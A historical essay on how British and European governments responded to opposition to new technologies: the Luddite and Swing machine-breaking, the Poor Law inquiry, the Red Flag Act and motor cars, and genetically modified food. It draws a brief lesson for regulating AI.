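The Rawfolds case came closest to a trial for machine-breaking. According to Calderdale Companion's *The Luddite attack on Cartwright's Mill*, prosecutors used a 1769 law that made it a capital crime to demolish a mill or begin to do so. They had to prove that the attackers meant to pull the building down, because damage alone did not carry the death penalty. The jury convicted five of the eight defendants. An official account of the executions described the men who robbed Brook's house as "mere robbers" with no aim except plunder, so it is doubtful whether all 17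 executed men were Luddites.

The threat of hanging gave accomplices a reason to talk, although critics of the 1812 bill had thought mainly about how it might keep neighbors quiet. George Mellor, one of the three men hanged for Horsfall's murder, refused to tell the authorities anything during almost three months in prison, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *The execution of George Mellor, William Thorpe & Thomas Smith* (2013). But two accomplices, Benjamin Walker and Joseph Carter, agreed to give evidence for the Crown and went free.

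The judge, Baron Thomson, also attributed the riots to a "strange delusion" that machinery harmed hand workers. In his speech, reproduced in Luddite Bicentenary's *Baron Thomson passes sentence on the convicted Luddites* (2013), he said this belief probably came from "the misrepresentations of artful and designing men". He combined the deficit model with the outside-agitator explanation. The croppers were right about the harm to their own trade, on which Parliament had twice taken evidence, though machinery may have benefited workers in general by making cloth cheaper.

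Thomson sentenced six other men to seven years' transportation for administering an illegal oath or helping to do so. He told one of them, John Baines the elder, that a new law would have made the offense punishable by death if Baines had committed it two days later.

### Dropping the death penalty and restoring it

When ministers tried to renew the 1812 Act, they could not point to any current danger. Hiley Addington, who moved the bill, accepted that calm had returned and said he would not have proposed such a law now, but he wanted to keep it as a precaution. Romilly objected that the Act was a temporary law for an emergency, and that the emergency and the distress behind it had both ended. Lockhart, who had voted for the Act in 1812, opposed renewing it because looms now stood idle only where there was nobody to work them. The bill passed its second reading by 37 votes to 15.

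On December 3 the attorney general offered a compromise that replaced death with transportation for life and made the law permanent. He still credited the Act's "salutary terror" with restoring order. He also claimed that convicts transported for life behaved better than those who expected to return home. According to Hansard, Romilly replied that a former governor of the colony had found the opposite.

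Smith welcomed the change three days later. According to Hansard, he said he was not surprised that people had been unwilling to prosecute, since many offenders were boys and girls of 16 or 17. William Best regretted losing the death penalty, because he thought the threat would have prevented crimes and so spared people from punishment. The final law, which Parliament passed on December 20, let judges sentence offenders to transportation for life or for at least seven years. The government had given way mainly because the danger had passed, and it never accepted Smith's argument that the death penalty had failed.

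Smith had expected a milder law to work better, but Horn records more frame-breaking in 1814 and again in 1816. The worst of the later attacks was at Loughborough in Leicestershire. *The Pentrich Rising* recounts that John Heathcoat's lace firm there cut wages by a third during the slump after the Napoleonic Wars. On June 28, 1816, 16 men led by James Towle broke into the factory and destroyed more than 50 frames. The authorities hanged Towle in November. He had refused to name the others, but another participant later identified some of them, and the authorities hanged six more men in April 1817.

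These men did not hang for frame-breaking either. The title page of the trial reports, reproduced by History of Information, gives Towle's offense as shooting at John Asher. Luddite Bicentenary's *The trial of the Luddite John Clarke* (2017) gives the same charge against eight later defendants, plus a count of aiding and abetting.

Parliament restored the death penalty for frame-breaking on July 11, 1817, to run until August 1820. The Statutes Project's text of *Punishment of Persons Destroying Stocking or Lace Frames* describes the change only as "expedient". Parliament acted three months after the last Loughborough hangings and a month after an armed rising in Derbyshire, so it was probably responding to both. But the courts had already hanged seven men for the Loughborough attack without this law.

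### Why the attacks died down

The timing rules out some explanations for the decline of Luddism in 1812. In Nottinghamshire, the attacks had largely subsided before the Act took effect. In the north, the large attacks on mills ended in the spring, months before the York trials. Cheaper food also came too late, since crowds in Leeds and Sheffield were still rioting over food prices in August 1812 and prices did not fall sharply until after the good harvest of 1813. The hangings and cheaper food may have helped to keep the peace afterwards, but they did not cause the decline.

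There is better evidence for the effect of troops. Horn puts the force sent against the Luddites at 12,000 soldiers, more than Wellington had when he began his campaign in Portugal and Spain in 1808. In Randall's account, soldiers hurried to the mill at Westhoughton on April 24 after a report of an attack, found no rioters and left, and the rioters then burned the mill down. Afterward the authorities coordinated their forces better and guarded the largest mills, while a Bolton magistrate, Colonel Fletcher, organized a mass roundup of suspects. Attacks on Lancashire's mills soon ended.

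Soldiers had less success around Nottingham, where workshops were small and scattered. They mostly drove the attackers into smaller, more secretive groups. According to Hansard, Lord Holland told the Lords in December 1813 that the Act had worked only because of the energy of Nottingham's town corporation. He had a political motive, because he was also defending the corporation against a law that had reduced its powers.

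Some attackers may have stopped because they had got what they wanted. By early April 1812, most of the small master dressers in Yorkshire who had bought shearing frames had taken them down or seen them smashed, and did not try to replace them. In Lancashire, after crowds attacked its factory on two successive days, the firm of Daniel Burton and Sons announced that it would no longer run its power looms. Its insurers had reportedly refused to cover the losses. Horn adds that Nottingham's knitters won higher wages and an end to the making of cut-ups, though neither lasted long.

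Trade also recovered. The government withdrew the Orders in Council in June 1812, and in late 1813 Romilly told the Commons that manufacturers were fully employed. Bathurst correctly replied that calm had returned before trade did. But trade helps explain why unrest returned in 1816, when the slump brought wage cuts.

On this evidence, troops did the most to end attacks on large mills, while whether frame-breaking resumed depended more on wages and trade. The death penalty for frame-breaking is the measure with the weakest evidence of any effect.

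### England and France

Horn makes the best case that repression worked. He considers both the number of attacks and whether manufacturers kept investing in machines after crowds had broken them, and in France many did not.

In July 1789, as the Revolution began, woolen workers marched into an industrial suburb of Rouen and destroyed textile machines built on English models. By the time the unrest in Normandy ended that autumn, crowds had broken more than 700 spinning jennies, machines that spun several threads at once. In September a crowd in Troyes murdered the mayor, whom placards had accused of favoring machines. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanized spinning, even though the ban would put at least 800 people out of work. Leading firms quietly dropped plans to buy more machines, and manufacturers moved into linen and hand-woven cotton.

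Artisans in Saint-Étienne burned the workshop of Jacques Sauvade, who had invested 5,000 livres in machinery for making metal goods. Sauvade had offered to delay his project until people believed it would provide work, and had given the mayor essential parts of a rolling mill. He asked for compensation for two years before receiving 1,500 livres, and eventually moved his fork-making business to a town in the Vosges.

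Horn contrasts Sauvade with James Hargreaves, the English inventor of the spinning jenny. After crowds in Lancashire broke his machines in the 1760s, Hargreaves started again in Nottinghamshire, which also had a reputation for machine-breaking. Horn argues that English manufacturers could take such risks because they faced no real threat of revolution and could rely on the state to back them. French manufacturers had seen attacks on machines merge with attacks on officials and the rich. By 1815 Britain was about a generation ahead in factory technology.

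Horn calls this interpretation provisional, and some historians disagree with it. Charles Ballot concluded that workers' hostility had not seriously held back machinery in France, and Frank Manuel agreed. The French authorities also punished attackers, hanging six people for their part in the Rouen riots of early August 1789. War, smuggling and shortages of raw materials and skilled workers also hurt French industry in later years, so the effect of fear is hard to isolate. Hargreaves moved more than 40 years before Parliament passed the 1812 Act. The comparison therefore supports reliable protection for manufacturers, but offers little evidence about the value of hanging frame-breakers.

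Even if Horn is right, a government can protect a mill without understanding why a crowd attacked it, because soldiers will stop people protesting about wages as well as people planning a revolution. At York, the state defeated the croppers even though its judge misdescribed their grievance. In the stocking trade, the problems the knitters had asked Parliament to address outlasted Luddism by decades. In the 1840s, a royal commission was still hearing complaints about frame rents and payment in goods.

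### The Swing riots

The next great wave of machine-breaking took place on farms. Farm laborers had worked through the winter threshing grain, using a hand flail to separate it from its husks, but threshing machines took much of that work away. On August 24, 1830, a gang of about two dozen men broke a machine at Wingmore, in the Elham Valley of Kent. Griffin notes that they had warned local farmers beforehand and attacked only those who kept using their machines. The riots that followed were named after "Swing", the signature on many threatening letters. As the riots spread across southern England, crowds also demanded higher wages, lower tithes (payments to the church) and more generous poor relief (parish support for people who could not maintain themselves).

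The first trial is good evidence for deterrence. A Kent court could have transported the Elham men for seven years but sentenced them to four days in jail. Workers elsewhere took this as vindication, and protests spread to other parts of the county.

The government was much harsher once the riots reached central southern England. Troops and special constables filled the jails in late November. Special commissions then heard 992 cases from five counties and passed 227 death sentences, of which five were carried out. Griffin also cites totals from the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé for all the affected counties. Out of 1,976 cases, the courts sent 644 people to prison, transported 505 and hanged 19. Breaking a threshing machine carried at most seven years' transportation, so the death sentences must have been for other crimes, such as arson or robbery.

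Harsh sentences did not keep the peace in East Anglia. After the 1816 riots at Ely and Littleport, a special commission sentenced 24 men to death, and five were hanged. In 1822 laborers in Norfolk and Suffolk broke threshing machines again. The courts tried nearly 120 people, and two were hanged for riot and arson, yet Norfolk laborers destroyed at least 29 more machines during the Swing riots.

The punishments of 1830–31 did not protect investment either. In many districts threshing machines did not return to general use until the early 1840s, and farmers who tried to repair or replace theirs risked arson. This differs from the pattern Horn describes in manufacturing. This may be partly because soldiers could guard a large mill but not every barn in a county. Farmers also had less reason than mill owners to defend their machines. Many small farmers could not afford one, and in 1822 a Norfolk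 farmer had bribed men to break a machine. William Cobbett, the radical journalist, argued after the riots that threshing machines were not profitable.

Concessions had mixed results. In northwest Wiltshire, early increases in wages and relief seem to have moderated the protests. Landowners in many places began letting small plots to laborers. But other employers and parishes went back on their promises. On December 4, 1830, road workers from West Chiltington in Sussex marched to the magistrates to complain that their parish had broken its agreement.

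### How far were machines to blame?

Many of the threshing machines had been in use for years before anyone attacked them. In West Sussex, the riots came almost 40 years after the first machine arrived. This delay raises the question of whether the machines caused the unrest or were convenient targets for people angry about wages and poor relief.

The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested this in *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), which they summarize in an article for LSE Business Review. They had no record of which farmers owned threshing machines, so they built one from newspaper advertisements and farming surveys of the period, then compared where the machines and the riots were. Riots were about twice as likely where farmers had adopted the machines, and machine-breaking, arson and attacks on people were all more common there.

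This correlation alone would not prove that machines caused riots. Farmers might have bought machines in places that were already troubled, for instance because wage disputes had made labor unreliable. The economists therefore used differences in soil to test whether the machines were responsible. Early threshing machines worked only on wheat, which was difficult to grow on heavy clay, so farmers on clay grew other cereals and bought fewer machines. They also saw fewer riots. Since soil should affect unrest only through the choice of crop, Caprettini and Voth conclude that the link is arguably causal.

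The weak point is the claim that soil affected unrest only through machines. Wheat districts may also have had longer winter unemployment or larger farms, and either could have led to unrest without any machines. Caprettini and Voth partly answer this by noting that wheat needs the same weather and cultivation methods as other major cereals. Their result is good evidence that machines helped determine where the riots happened, but it does not explain why they broke out in 1830.

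They also found that the link between threshing machines and unrest was weak near growing industrial towns. Farmers there bought the machines too, but there was little violence, presumably because laborers who lost their winter work could find other jobs. This suggests that jobs or income for displaced workers might have reduced the unrest, but most rural parishes could offer only poor relief.

### The Poor Law inquiry

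In 1832 the government appointed a royal commission to investigate poor relief. The riots were only one reason, as ratepayers had complained about the cost for decades. The commission sent questionnaires to parishes across England and Wales, and question 53 of the rural version asked about the causes and consequences of the riots and fires of 1830 and 1831. Parliament had refused to seek this kind of local explanation before it passed the frame-breaking bill.

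About one parish in ten replied. The respondents were usually clergymen, magistrates, parish officers or substantial farmers, so the replies included little from the laborers themselves. Some respondents blamed low wages, lack of work or threshing machines. Others blamed the beer shops that a recent law had allowed to open, radical writers such as Cobbett, or strangers passing through. Some blamed the way parishes ran poor relief.

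The commission's 1834 report, written mainly by the economist Nassau Senior and the reformer Edwin Chadwick, drew a much simpler conclusion from the parish returns. It said the answers, especially those to question 53, showed that discontent in every district was proportional to the money spent on relief and charity. It argued that relief led laborers to expect more than any parish could provide, and that they turned violent when disappointed.

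The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 followed from that diagnosis. It grouped parishes into unions under a central authority, which was to restrict relief outside the workhouse for able-bodied people. Conditions inside were supposed to be worse than those of the poorest independent laborer, so that only the desperate would apply.

The report's argument was flawed because parishes with low wages and little winter work would have had higher relief spending and more angry laborers even if relief did no harm. In *The Myth of the Old Poor Law and the Making of the New* (1963), the economist Mark Blaug compared relief spending across counties and argued that high relief was a response to low wages and seasonal unemployment, not their cause. In *The Poor Law Report Reexamined* (1964), he analyzed the parish replies, which the commissioners had printed but never properly tabulated. He found that topping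 up low wages from the rates, which the report attacked at length, had already become uncommon by 1832.

Later research has mostly supported Blaug on the main point. In *An Economic History of the English Poor Law* (1990), George Boyer used the same returns to argue that relief helped grain farmers keep laborers nearby through the winter so they would be available for the harvest. But he also found some support for a complaint of the time, that child allowances encouraged larger families. The old system had real faults, but neither scholar's findings support the claim that generous relief had made laborers riot.

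This is a stronger case of misdiagnosis than the debates of 1812, because the commissioners had asked the right question and had the answers. They were right that relief angered people, but they misunderstood why. Griffin describes protesters in the Sussex parish of Brede who wanted more generous relief and better treatment, and who wheeled an official in charge of relief out of the parish in a cart. In Hampshire, crowds destroyed the workhouses at Headley and Selborne.

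The 1834 Act led to hundreds of new workhouses. Rural England had no further rising on the scale of 1830, but in 1835 crowds in Kent and Suffolk attacked workhouses and the officials who ran the new system.

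## Was the Red Flag Act a response to public fear?

During the Luddite and Swing riots, the British government protected machines from the public. The Locomotives Act 1865, known as the Red Flag Act, is the usual example of the opposite error, in which lawmakers stifle a new technology to calm people who fear it. The Act required someone with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle and set speed limits of 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. According to the familiar account in *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* (Marsden, 2015), coach operators and railways lobbied intensely for the law, which then held back powered road transport for more than 25 years.

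The parliamentary debates suggest that the Act was not mainly a response to public fear. Many of the bill's supporters wanted more engines on the roads, and its critics complained that it was too lax.

### Tolls on steam engines

The law dealt with heavy steam engines, some of them 9 feet wide and weighing 14 tons. Steam coaches had carried passengers in the 1830s, but the next generation of engines came mostly from farming. As Nicholson (1982) explains in *A New Generation from New Roots, 1842–61*, workers were leaving the land while the growing cities needed more food. Contractors moved steam plows from farm to farm by road, and engineering firms used traction engines to haul boilers and other heavy loads.

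At first the main obstacle was the turnpike trusts, local bodies that maintained main roads and charged for their use. A man in Manchester tried hauling coal about seven miles by engine, which cost 2 shillings a ton before tolls, against 3 shillings and sixpence by horse. But the tolls were 4 shillings a ton for the engine and only threepence-halfpenny for horses, which made the engine much more expensive overall. The Earl of Caithness, who drove steam carriages himself, gave the Lords these figures in 1861, according to Hansard. The Manchester case had prompted a bill two years earlier, but the home secretary, Sir George Lewis, thought the experiments too limited to justify it, according to Hansard.

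The preamble to the *Locomotive Act 1861* acknowledged that some tolls might be "prohibitory". The Act based tolls for engines on weight and brought them into line with those on horse traffic. *The Losing Battle, 1861–81* (Nicholson, 1982) finds that the number of road steamers then grew faster because they had legal recognition and no longer faced discriminatory tolls. Caithness and the government both told the Lords that driving an engine on the road was already legal, so the Act recognised an existing right.

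Some members of the Commons wanted to let every borough refuse engines a license. Colonel Wilson Patten replied that this would stop the engines altogether, and the House rejected the idea by 103 votes to 32, according to Hansard. The Act instead let the home secretary restrict or ban engines where they proved dangerous.

Parliament changed the rules three more times by the end of 1896:

| | 1861 | 1865 | 1878 (England) | 1896 (light vehicles) |
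|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 10 mph, 5 in towns | 4 mph, 2 in towns | No change | 14 mph, which regulations cut to 12 |
| Minimum crew | Two, more with a train of wagons | Three, plus one with two or more wagons | No change | No special rule |
| Person in front | None | On foot, at least 60 yards ahead, with a red flag | On foot, at least 20 yards ahead, no flag | None |
| Tolls | By weight, in line with horse traffic | No change | No change | As for other carriages |

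### Why someone had to walk in front

The home secretary's power to restrict engines soon caused trouble. In 1865 Sir George Grey, then home secretary, told the Commons that people in several districts had complained about engines and that local magistrates had backed them. Chief constables had checked the facts. According to Hansard, Grey had never banned engines anywhere, but in several places he had confined them to the night, generally from 10 or 11 p.m. until 6 or 7 a.m. He said that fatal accidents had occurred and that the orders pleased residents. He also thought farmers and engine owners had a reasonable complaint, because their engines had to travel constantly between farms.

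A member named Holland introduced a bill to remove Grey's power. Its title in Hansard referred to "agricultural and other purposes". When the bill reached the Lords, the Earl of Hardwicke said that people had appealed to the home secretary so often that the orders had almost stopped a valuable form of haulage. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two engines and had farms five miles apart, said he would have to give the engines up if he could move them only between midnight and six, because getting them into a field in the dark was very hard.

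So the bill was a bargain. Farmers could use their engines by day, and the engines could be wider and heavier than before. In return, the bill reduced the speed limits and required a third crew member to walk ahead and warn people with horses. A limit of 4 miles an hour hardly affected the owner of a steam plow, but it ruled out fast passenger steam carriages.

The Commons debated how far ahead of the locomotive the walker should be. One member wanted 100 yards, and another objected that this was too far. The House voted 90 to 32 to change "not less" than 60 yards to "not more". In the Lords, the Earl of Carnarvon pointed out that a man could then obey the rule by walking five yards in front, where he would be useless. He and Viscount Melville both thought the bill removed valuable safeguards. According to Hansard, Carnarvon described the walker as signaling with his hand, and nobody in that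 debate mentioned a flag. The Lords then sent the bill to a select committee, and the final Act required "not less" than 60 yards and a red flag. The committee probably added the flag to give a clearer signal than a raised hand.

Some members thought the House was giving way to fear. One said there "appeared to be a panic" about public safety, although engines had been traveling around the country for years. Another had a certificate from the authorities in Rochester, where engines had used the narrow streets for seven years without an accident. Caithness had driven 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats and claimed he had not frightened a single horse. He blamed carters who grabbed their horses by the head and shook them when they saw an engine coming. But he accepted that engines could frighten horses and approved of having a man 60 yards ahead.

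Parliament therefore had evidence that engines had run in some towns for years without trouble, and that people elsewhere had died in accidents. Given those accidents, a warning for riders on narrow lanes was a reasonable precaution in 1865.

### Who wanted restrictions?

Frightened horses were the most common complaint, followed by damage to roads. In 1865 an MP named Greenwood tried to stop the bill at its final Commons reading because he thought it too permissive. According to Hansard, he said that many roads were too narrow for engines and could not stand the wear. In a later debate Bromley Davenport described an engine that broke through the surface about every 50 yards for eight miles, doing £100 of damage. Supporters of the engines replied that broad wheels rolled a road flat and that heavily loaded wagons did the harm. Members also worried about weak bridges, smoke, and ratepayers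 having to pay for repairs. They hardly mentioned exploding boilers in 1865.

There is also some evidence of a more general dislike. In 1860 Darby Griffith told the Commons he could not conceive how steam carriages could ever be safe on public roads, according to Hansard. Colonel Chaplin, who introduced a reform bill in 1877, said people had urged him to "put a stop to those nasty things altogether". The bookseller Elton Engineering Books blames many of the restrictions on public prejudice in its description of *Locomotives on Roads*, an 1873 parliamentary report. But officials never measured what the public thought, and the complaints Grey described came from particular districts, so they did not amount to a backlash.

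Turnpike trusts and other local authorities did obstruct steam vehicles, but mainly before these laws. In the 1830s a steam coach ran between Gloucester and Cheltenham four times a day. According to an article in Dickens Journals Online, somebody disabled its machinery by covering part of the road with a thick layer of rough stones, and the tolls were more than the coach could earn. Caithness said that authorities near Glasgow had also laid stones in the way of a coach built by the engineer John Scott Russell, which wore out two pairs of wheels on every journey. The 1861 Act curbed this kind of obstruction by limiting the tolls.

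The claim that railways and coach operators were behind the 1865 Act has much less support. It would fit Juma's view that threatened industries often drive resistance. But nobody spoke up for either industry in the main debates of 1861 and 1865, and Marsden identifies no company or campaign. Lobbying does not always appear in Hansard, so this does not rule out private pressure.

The lobbying on record was in favor of engines. In the Lords, Caithness read out letters from engineering firms praising the engines. Nicholson notes that a company formed in 1861 to sell traction engines recruited a member of Parliament, William McCormick, as a director. When a Commons committee examined the law in 1873, 12 of its 15 witnesses had an interest in making or promoting road engines, according to one member's count in Hansard.

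### Dropping the flag

The 1865 Act was temporary, and Parliament renewed it each year. By 1873 the member for Salford, Cawley, thought the flag was out of place. He proposed raising the speed limits to 8 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns. According to Hansard, the home secretary, Henry Bruce, agreed that the law needed some change, because engines had improved and the existing Acts were only "tentative measures". But he pointed out that children played in village streets, and said no government department could supply the information needed to settle the matter. Cawley withdrew his bill in return for an inquiry.

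Witnesses told the 1873 committee that the flag frightened horses, and even those who opposed the engines admitted that horses soon got used to them. Chaplin cited this evidence when he introduced his own bill in 1877, but other members thought the government should introduce such a law, and he withdrew this bill too. The government acted a year later. George Sclater-Booth, the minister responsible, said the flag "did more harm than good", and Colonel Beaumont joked that the man carrying it was there to frighten the horses first and help them afterward. Hansard records that Sclater-Booth had spent two years discussing the changes with people who made and used engines.

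The *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878* removed the flag requirement in England and let the person walking in front of the engine stay 20 yards ahead. It also allowed local authorities to close roads to engines for up to eight hours a day, and counties to charge up to £10 a year for a license. Engines used only for farming did not need one. Some counties exceeded their powers by keeping the flag requirement in their bylaws. Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023) recounts that Henry Hewetson, an agent for Benz cars, got around one such rule by having his son carry an inch of red ribbon tied to a pencil.

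Parliament took 13 years to drop the red flag requirement, which may have caused some of the accidents it was meant to prevent. It kept the speed limits and the requirement for a crew of three. The flag was a bad remedy for a real problem, and the inquiry that showed this could have been held earlier.

### How the law caught the car

The first cars with internal combustion engines appeared in Germany in the mid-1880s. They were light and fairly quiet, but the 1861 Act covered locomotives "propelled by other than Animal Power", and the courts applied the law to almost any vehicle not powered by a horse or a person's legs. A small car therefore needed a crew of three, one of them on foot, and had to obey the same speed limit as a steam plow.

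On January 20, 1896, police in the Kent village of Paddock Wood stopped Walter Arnold, who ran a traction engine business and also sold Benz cars. According to a newspaper report quoted by Snopes in *Walter Arnold, January 1896*, he faced four charges: not having three people in charge of the car with one walking in front, not displaying his name and address, exceeding 2 miles an hour, and having no county license. The charges did not mention a flag. Many retellings add that he was doing 8 miles an hour and that a policeman chased him on a bicycle, but Snopes found no source from the time for either detail.

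Arnold's lawyer argued that Parliament had not been thinking of such vehicles, and said the Local Government Board, the department responsible, had admitted this. The magistrates replied that it was not for them "to inquire into future legislation" and convicted him. According to the Institution of Engineering and Technology's article *January 28, 1896*, he was fined 5 shillings plus just over £2 in costs on the first charge, and 1 shilling plus 9 shillings in costs on each of the others.

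George Johnston had made the same argument in Glasgow a few weeks earlier, after driving a car through streets that were closed to locomotives from 9 until 5. The IET's article says the court acquitted him, but Snopes, quoting the Glasgow Herald's report of the case, says the judge fined him two shillings and sixpence. Both men sold cars and stood to gain from a change in the law, so Arnold may have been looking for a test case.

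Ministers had already accepted the argument for reform. The previous government had prepared a bill, and Lord Harris reintroduced it in the Lords in 1896. According to Hansard, he said that people who wanted to make and use these vehicles faced "impediments which did not exist elsewhere". The bill kept the old Acts but exempted a new class of "light locomotives" from them. Under vLex's text of the *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*, these had to weigh less than three tons unladen, pull no more than one other vehicle, and emit no visible smoke or vapor in normal use. In the Commons, Sir John Dorington proposed a maximum of 10 miles an hour instead of 14. According to Hansard, Henry Chaplin, the minister in charge, asked him not to press the point because the subject was new and more experience would help.

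The Act took effect on November 14, 1896, and motorists celebrated by driving from London to Brighton. Marsden describes this as the repeal of the Red Flag Act, but the 1865 law still governed heavy engines. In 1916, Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives Article IL* still warned owners of these engines about the speed limits of 4 and 2 miles an hour.

### Did the Act cost Britain its car industry?

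Britain did fall behind. Nicholson (1982) writes in *The Birth of a Giant, 1862–93* that Britain had led in powered road vehicles for a century, but by about 1890 France and Germany had more cars than ever before and France had the beginnings of an industry. Henry Chaplin blamed the law, telling the Commons in 1896 that England was "greatly behind other countries" and that the existing rules kept the new vehicles from the public (Hansard). He was promoting his own bill, but his explanation was plausible. Companies would have struggled to sell a car whose owner had to employ someone to walk in front of it. According to the enthusiast site Motorcycle Timeline, the British inventor J. D. Roots exported all the motor tricycles he made to France because of the law.

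The restrictions may also have discouraged inventors much earlier. J. B. Hilditch, who tried to start a steam coach service, later recalled that "the stringency of the Act was fatal", because he could test his vehicles only after midnight. But Motorcycle Timeline places his attempt around 1862, before the law required anyone to carry a flag. His complaint fits the home secretary's orders restricting such vehicles to night travel, which the 1865 Act abolished.

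The claim that the Act stopped innovation for a quarter of a century is too strong. In 1877 Colonel Chaplin said manufacturers all agreed that the use of road engines had grown faster in the previous five years than ever before. But these were traction engines, and their success is little evidence of how a light passenger vehicle would have fared. The steam coaches of the 1830s had failed before the Act passed, so the Act cannot explain why Britain had no passenger vehicles to build on.

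Other explanations do not depend on the law. Worcester People and Places' *The Horseless Carriage* (2023) suggests that successful railways and cheap coal gave British engineers less reason to be interested in the internal combustion engine, although it also blames horse-loving landowners in Parliament. Good trains also reduced demand for long road journeys. French firms spent heavily developing Daimler's engine after 1887, and that experience would have given them a lead whatever the British speed limit.

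If the law had been the only obstacle, British car manufacturers should have recovered quickly after it ended in 1896. In *Tube, train, tram, and car* (1903), Beavan estimated that Britain had about 10,000 cars, only a tenth of them British-made. This suggests that other obstacles remained, but British manufacturers may also have needed more time to catch up with rivals who started earlier. The law probably delayed British carmaking by some years, mainly between the first practical cars of the late 1880s and 1896, but nobody has shown that Britain lost the industry because of it.

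### An outdated rule

The 1865 Act is a poor example of misdiagnosis, because officials had local complaints, police checks and fatal accidents to support their belief that engines frightened horses and blocked narrow roads. There is also no good evidence that railways or coach operators shaped the law to serve their own interests. Farmers, who wanted to use their engines by day, had the clearest influence of any interest group.

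By the 1890s the same rules had become overregulation, because they treated a light car as if it were a 14-ton steam engine. This was likely to happen because the law covered nearly every vehicle that did not use animal power, including kinds not yet invented, and because Parliament kept renewing the temporary Act without keeping the rules current as vehicles changed. Once cars arrived, ministers acted quickly by the standards of the time, but by then French and German firms had been selling them for years.

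The Red Flag Act supports a narrow warning about regulating AI, that a rule written for one kind of system may also cover later systems with different risks. An expiration date will not prevent this if legislators renew the law without checking whether it still fits. The Act is weaker evidence for the claim that opponents of AI regulation usually cite it to support, that a frightened public leads to ruinous laws. Nor is its history a general argument against regulation, because road steamers multiplied after 1861 under a national law that overrode hostile local tolls.

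## What did European governments get wrong about opposition to genetically modified food?

Genetically modified (GM) crops carry genes that scientists have altered or inserted, for example to make soybeans survive weedkiller or maize kill the insects that eat it. Food made from these crops has met broad opposition in Europe since 1996. European governments had opinion surveys, and they paid social scientists to study the objections, so there is good evidence of both what the public objected to and what officials thought the objections were.

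Many officials believed people misunderstood the science and overestimated the risk. The laws they passed focused on safety checks and labels. People wanted both, but they also asked why anyone needed GM food, who would profit from it and whether they could trust the institutions in charge. The laws did much less to address those questions.

### Three decades of law

By 1990 European law required approval before anyone could release or sell a GM organism. According to *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001), industry and the EU's executive, the European Commission, hoped these rules would prevent public opposition. But controversy began in 1996, when the first cargoes of GM soy and maize arrived from the United States. The EU issued no new approvals after April 1998, and in June 1999 its environment ministers established an unofficial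 moratorium. Large retailers promised to keep GM ingredients out of at least their own brands, and manufacturers changed their recipes.

The EU then rewrote its rules. A 2001 directive covered the release of GM organisms into the environment, and two 2003 regulations covered GM food, animal feed, labeling and tracing products through the supply chain. Approvals resumed in May 2004, when the EU allowed imports of a variety of GM sweet corn. By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel, without deciding whether GM food was safe, ruled that the moratorium had caused undue delay and that six countries had banned particular GM products without a proper risk assessment.

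In 2015 the EU let national governments ban the growing of GM crops for reasons other than safety, such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. Seventeen countries and four regions (in Belgium and the United Kingdom) did so that year. In 2026 the EU relaxed its rules for some gene-edited plants, but the change will not apply until July 2028.

### What officials thought the public believed

Marris and Wynne's PABE project, funded by the Commission, studied officials as well as the public. In Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, it held at least 20 long interviews per country with civil servants, scientific advisers, biotechnology firms, food companies, farmers' unions and campaign groups. The researchers also attended these organizations' meetings and read their publications. They identified ten common beliefs about the public, which they called myths because people repeated them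 as obvious truths that needed no evidence, and compared them with what ordinary people said in focus groups.

| Belief about the public | What the focus groups suggested |
|---|---|
| Ignorance of science is the main cause of opposition | People knew little genetics and admitted it, but their main concerns did not rest on mistakes about it |
| People are either for or against GM organisms | Most were ambivalent and judged different products differently |
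| People accept GM medicine and reject GM food because only medicine benefits them | They did prefer medicine, but partly because they thought its testing, information and monitoring were better |
| Europeans are being selfish toward the world's poor | They liked the idea of feeding the poor but doubted that companies would pursue it |
| People want labels so that they can choose for themselves | They also wanted to send manufacturers a message and make it possible to trace any harm |
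| People wrongly think GM food is unnatural | They did call it unnatural, but said the same of pesticides and some ordinary breeding |
| Mad cow disease destroyed trust in regulators | They regarded that episode as typical of how institutions behave |
| People demand zero risk | They took uncertainty for granted and objected when officials denied it |
| Objections are ethical or political and have nothing to do with risk | Ethical worries were tied up with doubts about whether anyone could predict the effects |
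| Sensational media manipulate the public | Researchers did not design the groups to test this, but other studies found that people judge news reports critically |

Officials were right that people knew little about genetics, wanted labels and preferred GM medicine to GM food. Marris and colleagues mostly disputed how officials explained these facts.

One survey question shows how the ignorance explanation spread. In 1999 the EU's regular opinion survey, the Eurobarometer, asked whether it was true that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while GM tomatoes do. Thirty-five percent of respondents believed this, another 35 percent knew it was false, and 30 percent said they did not know. Yet the researchers often heard people in the debate claim that 70 percent of the public believed it. People who knew the right answer could still have asked who would benefit from GM tomatoes.

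Officials also often said that people had resisted trains and cars at first but got used to them. The researchers replied that governments had regulated those technologies heavily before people accepted them, and that some early fears, such as cars killing pedestrians, had come true.

Campaigners against GM food held many of the same beliefs as officials. Some focused on possible health risks because they too assumed that shoppers cared mainly about themselves. They also worried that GM medicines might make the technology more acceptable. The members of the public whom officials met through their work were usually these campaigners. Otherwise, officials relied on news coverage and the headline results of surveys for their picture of public opinion.

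### What people asked instead

Between September 1998 and October 1999, the PABE team held 70 two-hour sessions with 432 people in 55 groups, 11 in each country. The team chose people of different ages, education and backgrounds, and as far as possible left out anyone who worked in farming, biotechnology or the media. Outside Germany, it did not tell them beforehand that the topic was GM food. In the standard session, people spent the first half hour talking about food and farming in general. The researcher then introduced GM organisms with a short definition and some examples, and finally presented typical arguments from a regulator, a company and an environmental group. This order let people raise their own concerns before hearing those arguments.

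The team expected the countries to differ, but the groups raised much the same questions everywhere:

- Why do we need GM food, and who will benefit from it?
- Who decided to develop it, and why did nobody tell us before it reached the shops?
- Can regulators stand up to large companies and enforce their own rules?
- Has anyone assessed the long-term effects?
- Who will be responsible if something goes wrong?

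Participants seldom began with a firm position. They became more hostile as the discussion went on, because they could not find satisfactory answers.

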